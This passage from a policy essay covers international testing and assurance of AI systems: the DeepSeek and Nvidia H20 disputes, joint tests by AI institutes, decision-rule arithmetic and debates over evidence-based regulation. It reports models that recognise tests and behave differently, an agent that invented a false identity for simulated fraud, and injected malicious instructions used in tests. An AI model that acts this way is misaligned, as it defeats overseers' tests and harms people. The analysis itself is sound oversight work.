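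In April 2025 the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' requests to a subsidiary of ByteDance, then TikTok's owner. The company said it had stopped sending that text on 10 April. The commission told it to delete what it had already transferred and to establish a legal basis for later transfers. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

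In this case, the findings led the regulator both to impose the restriction and to lift it, and the restriction was narrow from the start. The regulator could observe where the app sent data, the law defined what counted as a violation, and the company could correct the fault without anyone having to trust its intentions. The decision was also politically easier than a ban would have been. Several ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers over security concerns that changes to a privacy policy could not fully resolve.

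The restored app has little to do with the danger that concerned American legislators in 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Rules about how the app handles personal data could not have prevented the breaches.

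### Nvidia's H20 chip in China

China also made accusations against an American product, the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The American government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the chip, citing American legislators' calls for location tracking in exported chips.

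David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in a blog post that the company's chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware. He also argued that they never should, because hackers could exploit any secret control. Nvidia had a commercial reason not to build in such a control, since its discovery would damage the company's sales everywhere. But a company that had built one would have issued the same denial, so the denial provided almost no evidence either way.

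Beijing's evidence was no better, since a proposal to add tracking to future chips suggests, if anything, that existing chips lacked it. An independent laboratory could have examined the H20 for hidden controls, but finding none would not have proved that none existed. Chinese officials also wanted Chinese companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, so they had a reason to discourage H20 purchases whatever an inspection found.

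Nvidia's answer did not change the verdict or the reasons for it. Within weeks, according to press reports, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its finance chief blamed the weak sales on geopolitics and Chinese competition. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, which left the H20 with little commercial importance.

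## What this means for international assurance of AI systems

Nvidia's denial that its chips contained back doors did little to persuade Beijing, partly because nobody both sides trusted had examined the chips. The usual remedy is assurance, which means evidence, checked by someone other than the maker, that a system meets a stated standard. In an international scheme, a government would rely on tests of an AI system by another government or by a laboratory both governments accept. Governments have been building parts of such a scheme since 2024.

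### What governments have built so far

The closest thing to an international testing body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States set up in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", and the members now concentrate on how to measure AI systems.

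They have tested models together three times. In November 2024 they tested one openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B, and NIST described the aim as exploring methods, not producing findings about safety. A test in early 2025 examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

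The third test was the largest, and it covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists nine participants, not including the United States. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. Human graders judged that the stronger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the weaker one about 23%. Two other AI models graded the same behaviour. They disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the grader, and were usually too lenient. This may be the exercise's most useful finding, because institutes increasingly use AI models as graders to avoid slow and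 expensive human grading.

In July 2026 the network completed its first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, which are the matters an official deciding whether to admit a model would most want settled. The members will work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's and South Korea's institutes also agreed that month to exchange methods and support common standards, as ISED's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes. (ISED is Canada's innovation ministry.)

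The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems, and does not pass or fail any model. For the second edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while more than 100 experts had full control of the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes. Leaving them out probably makes the report easier to accept for governments that disagree about policy.

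The United States has taken its own approach to testing AI models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the White House decided to keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in October, and outsiders did not know whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Other countries can hardly plan a joint scheme around American models until they know whether it does.

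### Why a passed AI test is weaker evidence than a yield measurement

The cable that Americans lowered beside a bomb in Kazakhstan did not change the force of the explosion, but an AI model may behave differently when it is under test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response. In the third joint test, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. One agent invented a false identity, used it to apply for an American social security number, and advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

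An agent that would refuse to commit real fraud may commit simulated fraud in a test and look worse than it is, while a dangerous model that recognises the test may look better than it is. NAAIMES asks testers to report any sign that a model has noticed the test, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. Nobody can yet reliably measure this unstated awareness.

Testers may also miss an ability that somebody finds later. A successful cyberattack in the laboratory shows that a model can carry one out, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor instructions or gave the model too little computing time. In the third joint test, bugs in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed. In some tasks, the Canadian team found that models seemed harder to trick in Farsi than in English, but it concluded that they were simply worse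 at carrying out the malicious instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Yield estimates also have errors, but seismologists knew roughly how large they were, and better calibration let them correct old recordings. Testers can't correct an old AI result in this way and have to run the test again.

Finally, a test result applies to one version of a model. Developers can change a model's abilities with cheap further training, and different companies may run the same model with different settings and abilities. If a government approves version 5 in June, the test results behind that approval are weaker evidence about version 5.1 in September. NAAIMES therefore tells testers to record the version, the provider and the settings.

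Even careful statistics cover only part of this uncertainty. In an example from ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly probably has a true success rate between 74% and 89% on similar questions. That range accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for the possibility that the model recognises the test or is later updated. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to show that results mean much outside the tested settings.

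Some properties of AI systems are as easy to measure as contamination in fish. South Korea's privacy regulator could observe where DeepSeek's app sent data and check again after the company changed the app. The difficulties above mostly concern what a general-purpose model might do when someone is determined to misuse it or when it acts on its own.

### How many passed tests would be enough

The decision rule can show how weaker tests affect a government under political pressure. In the earlier example, the government gains 10 from admission, risks a loss of 100, puts the probability of danger at 0.2 and gains 6 politically from a ban. Its threshold for the probability of danger is 0.04, so the tests need a combined likelihood ratio of 6.

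Suppose a test catches 60% of dangerous systems (d = 0.6) and passes every safe one. If the government fully trusts the tester, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4 = 2.5. If the developer runs the test and the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer would report a pass whatever the result (s = 0.1), the ratio falls to 1/[0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4], or about 2.2.

| Passed tests | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards | Decision |
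|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | Ban |
| One, from the distrusted developer | 2.2 | 0.10 | Ban |
| That test and a trusted, independent one | 5.4 | 0.044 | Ban |
| Two trusted, independent tests | 6.25 | 0.038 | Allow |

Distrust of the developer matters little here, because its own test is almost as informative as a trusted one. The main problem is the test itself. If the same distrusted developer had a test with a detection rate of 0.95, a single pass would have a ratio of about 6.9, which would be enough. The earlier finding that a test's source matters more than its precision holds only when the test is fairly good, and many AI tests are not yet that good.

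The table multiplies the ratios, which is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that a dangerous system that passes one test is no more likely than any other dangerous system to pass the next. This is a strong assumption for AI, because two institutes may use the same public questions or overlook the same trick. If the second trusted test catches only half of the dangerous systems that the first one missed, the combined ratio falls from 6.25 to 5, and the ban stays. The network's shared methods make results easier to compare, but they also make it more likely that all the members will miss the same thing.

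If one dangerous system in five recognises every test and behaves well throughout, even a thousand passes cannot raise the ratio above 5. A model that recognises tests has the same effect on the formula as a sender who fakes results, except that replacing the tester does not help. After two trusted passes the estimate is 0.038, but a one in 500 chance that the next update makes a safe system dangerous would push it back above 0.04. The margin is thin here only because of the numbers chosen, but a government that stands to gain a lot politically from a ban will often have thin margins.

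### Agreeing the standard, choosing the tester and granting access

An assurance scheme starts with agreement on what to measure and what result counts as a pass. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Most AI thresholds that governments have written down concern the computing power used in training, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts using such a figure to decide which models get a closer look, but not to define risk.

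The most likely failure is that countries agree to measure something easy that isn't what worries the country receiving the results. Exporters of genetically modified crops, for example, sent toxicity data to voters who objected to multinational companies. According to a UK AISI summary, France's institute advises testers to establish first what decision their work will inform and what results would change it. This is a good safeguard, because if a government cannot name such a result, the tests are not worth paying for. The standard should also specify a baseline for comparison. In the Fable 5 dispute, much depended on whether weaker public models could do the same things, and nobody had settled beforehand whether that mattered.

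The parties also have to choose a tester. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for testers. They want AI companies to admit several outside organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Under the letter's conditions, no leading AI company could own these organisations or base their pay on their findings. Six American companies promised in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, outside testers still face conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess.

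These conditions would help with distrust of the company, but a foreign government may also distrust the company's country, and therefore an American laboratory with no commercial ties to OpenAI. Britain's Huawei laboratory would have failed the ownership condition, yet the British government, which directed its work, believed its harsh reports. In an international scheme, the receiving government's control over the test probably matters more than the tester's formal independence. However, that government's officials may then choose compliant experts, as interior ministries did in the EU's migration network.

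The tester then needs access to the model, and this is the weakest step. The EU's AI Office has published legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, whereas the American order sets a classified threshold, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Even the EU's code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" it asks for. RUSI adds that companies hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is also a regulator. South Korea's institute seems to have the same worry in mind, as its director, quoted by ISED, calls it a "sherpa" and not a regulator. That may win cooperation, but a result matters only if it reaches somebody with the power to make decisions.

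A government outside the scheme can also cut off access, as American sanctions did to the Huawei laboratory and as Washington briefly did when it asked companies to withhold models from Britain's institute. An agreement between governments would be harder to break quietly than the current voluntary arrangements with companies. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can download and test them. The United States can therefore examine many Chinese models without permission, using its own testers, whom it trusts. If a good result still doesn't change its policy, distrust of the testers can't be the reason.

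### Testing and reporting

At Fukushima, several laboratories measured water from the same container and compared their results. AI institutes can copy much of this by running the same model on the same tasks. But the laboratories already agreed on what tritium is, whereas AI institutes also have to agree on what they are measuring. In the third joint test, graders who read the same record of an agent's actions sometimes disagreed about whether it had done harm. For example, they could reasonably differ on whether an agent leaks private information if it sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

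If institutes publish their test questions, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not, and later scores become worthless. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large share private. Scale AI recently built a 600-question chemistry test with the American institute, now called CAISSI rather than CAISI. The company argues that governments need tests that models have never seen, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But a suspicious government will not accept a test it cannot inspect. Each government could instead write its own hidden questions and show them to the others only after every model has answered. Each set of questions could be used only once, which is expensive, but tests written separately would also be less likely to share the same blind spots.

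When testers report their findings, ISED asks them to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model version, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The experiments on officials suggest that testers should also state how many attempts they made, give failure rates alongside pass rates, and keep the report short.

Testers can also preregister their method, which NAAIMES considers best practice. This means writing the method down and having others approve it before the model arrives, which makes it harder to run 20 tests and report the best five. It would also help if governments wrote down at the same time what they would do after each possible result. Vague reports let each side draw the conclusion it wants, as happened with the British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

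Reporting fails most simply when a government tells its testers to stop, as the US government reportedly told CAISI in June 2026. Secrecy can be justified when publishing a report would show people how to attack something. But a foreign government that sees no report can't tell whether the findings were dangerous or embarrassing, or whether there were any. ISED suggests publishing a summary, giving trusted governments more detail and giving the developer the full findings.

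### The government's response and the right to appeal

Assurance depends on governments acting on test results, and they often don't, even when the tests are their own. American cities did not adopt most of the messages they had tested, and China stopped processing Japanese seafood exporters' forms even though its own scientists' tests had come back clean.

A default rule would address that kind of delay. De Mooy proposes setting a maximum length for the American review and leaving a company free to release its model when the time runs out. A government that wanted more time would have to invoke a specific law, give its reasons, and choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as approval with conditions or a limited release. The European votes on modified crops show how much a default can matter.

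Release by default suits a model that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it. It is much riskier for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. For those, a government could reasonably insist on making a decision before release, though it should still have to decide by a deadline.

The list of outcomes also makes weak tests more useful. Suppose a government limits a system to vetted organisations, which cuts the possible harm from 100 to 50 and the benefit from 10 to 9. If the political gain is still 6, the threshold rises to (9 − 6)/50 = 0.06. The developer's own test and one trusted test, which together were not enough to lift the ban, are now enough to justify limited access. The US government did something similar in June 2026 when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before it released Fable 5 to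 everyone. About 100 organisations had approved access by August, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them, so foreign and smaller organisations had no way to apply.

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the developer knows what it is appealing against. De Mooy would require the government to explain its evidence and reasoning, say how the developer could get the restriction lifted, and allow an appeal to a different authority. The court cases partly support this proposal. Anthropic's technical evidence counted heavily only in the court applying a law that required a risk of sabotage. An international agreement should therefore make restrictions depend on a finding of fact that an appeal body can check.

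Appeals would still be slow, and models are replaced quickly. The campaign to sell Plan B without a prescription took 12 years, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 in less than three months. There are also few experts to judge an appeal. In the hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body faulted a panel for consulting two scientists who had worked on the assessments under challenge. Many leading AI testers have worked for the institutes or the companies, so an appeal body would often face the same objection. A quick retest by an institute that took no part in the original test may be the most that a scheme can offer in time.

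### How much evidence should come before regulation?

All these steps assume that governments should wait for evidence before they act, but AI researchers disagree about how far they should. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others, argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This approach is attractive because a government that restricts a technology on a guess may give up large benefits for nothing.

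Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for strong evidence can prevent governments from getting it. Companies know the most about their own systems and publish what suits them. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch, after nine successes that had reassured its engineers. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 signatories had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

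Their own proposal separates rules about what developers may do from rules about how developers work and what they must document. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, but think it is a reason to adopt the second kind quickly, because documentation produces evidence. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and Britain one, its testing institute. They answer the objection that these measures would burden developers by saying that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also say that documentation would lead to stricter rules, as some fear, only if the evidence was persuasive.

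The other side has since moved in the same direction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. It recommends "evidence-generating policy", with more transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) still puts rigorous evidence and scientific consensus first, and wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise that consensus. Bommasani concedes that the AI industry's funding of the conference is a concern, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

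The two camps now agree on most of what governments should do first, but they still differ on how long a government may delay restrictions while the evidence comes in. The decision rule suggests that this depends on how large H is compared with V. When H is much larger, a government should restrict a system even at a low probability of danger, without first asking for proof of harm. It loses less by waiting when the two are closer.

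The foreign disputes complicate the argument because a demand for more evidence delays whoever has to supply it, a point neither side discusses much. The regulator had to supply it in the tobacco case, and the exporter did in the seafood case. Casper and colleagues call the cost of a mistaken registration requirement "practically negligible", which is plausible for a company and its own government. But for foreign companies, paperwork can amount to a ban. Slow re-registration kept almost all Japanese seafood exporters out of China even after the country had reopened its market. A documentation rule for foreign AI developers should therefore include a deadline for the officials who process the documents.

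### Assurance between rivals

There are strong reasons to expect little from assurance between the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the summer 2026 summits showed the two countries moving further apart. Each gains a lot politically by keeping the other's products out, and once that gain exceeds the benefit of admitting them, no test result will change the decision. American officials have cited both the weakness and the strength of Chinese models as reasons to avoid them.

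The tests that matter most for security are also the hardest to share. A good test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, for example, contains detailed questions and answers about chemical weapons. ISED would let vetted recipients see such material and names the network's members, which do not include China, as suitable recipients. A rival that joins a test also learns something about how the other side finds weaknesses, even if it never accepts the result.

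Nuclear testing is a partial precedent for assurance between rival states. American and Soviet specialists measured the yield of each other's bombs without needing to know how the bombs worked. Rivals could likewise start with questions that reveal little about how their AI systems work, such as whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop. An accident in which an AI agent damaged systems in several countries would also give both sides a reason to want comparable facts.

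The argument for starting early is that people who already know each other can check a claim quickly. AI Safety Asia (2026) argues that joint testing builds the trust that lets regulators "pick up the phone" before an incident escalates. The group promotes such exchanges, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some of the history supports it. Britain could judge the American dossier on Huawei in 2020 because it had run its own laboratory for nine years. American and Soviet scientists who had worked together in 1986 helped make the official experiment of 1988 easier to imagine.

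Early agreement also reduces the evidence needed, because the political gain from a ban is usually small before a dispute. If that gain were 2 instead of 6 in the worked example, the tests would need a combined ratio of only 2.9, which the developer's own test and one trusted test would more than meet. Governments also have less reason to bend the standard in their own favour when they don't yet know whose model will fail.

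But an arrangement made before a dispute has to last through it. Joint work did not stop China from closing its market to Japanese seafood, or the US government from interrupting the British institute's access to American models. Earlier cooperation may have helped Britain regain that access within weeks, but the role of a British minister's lobbying is better documented.
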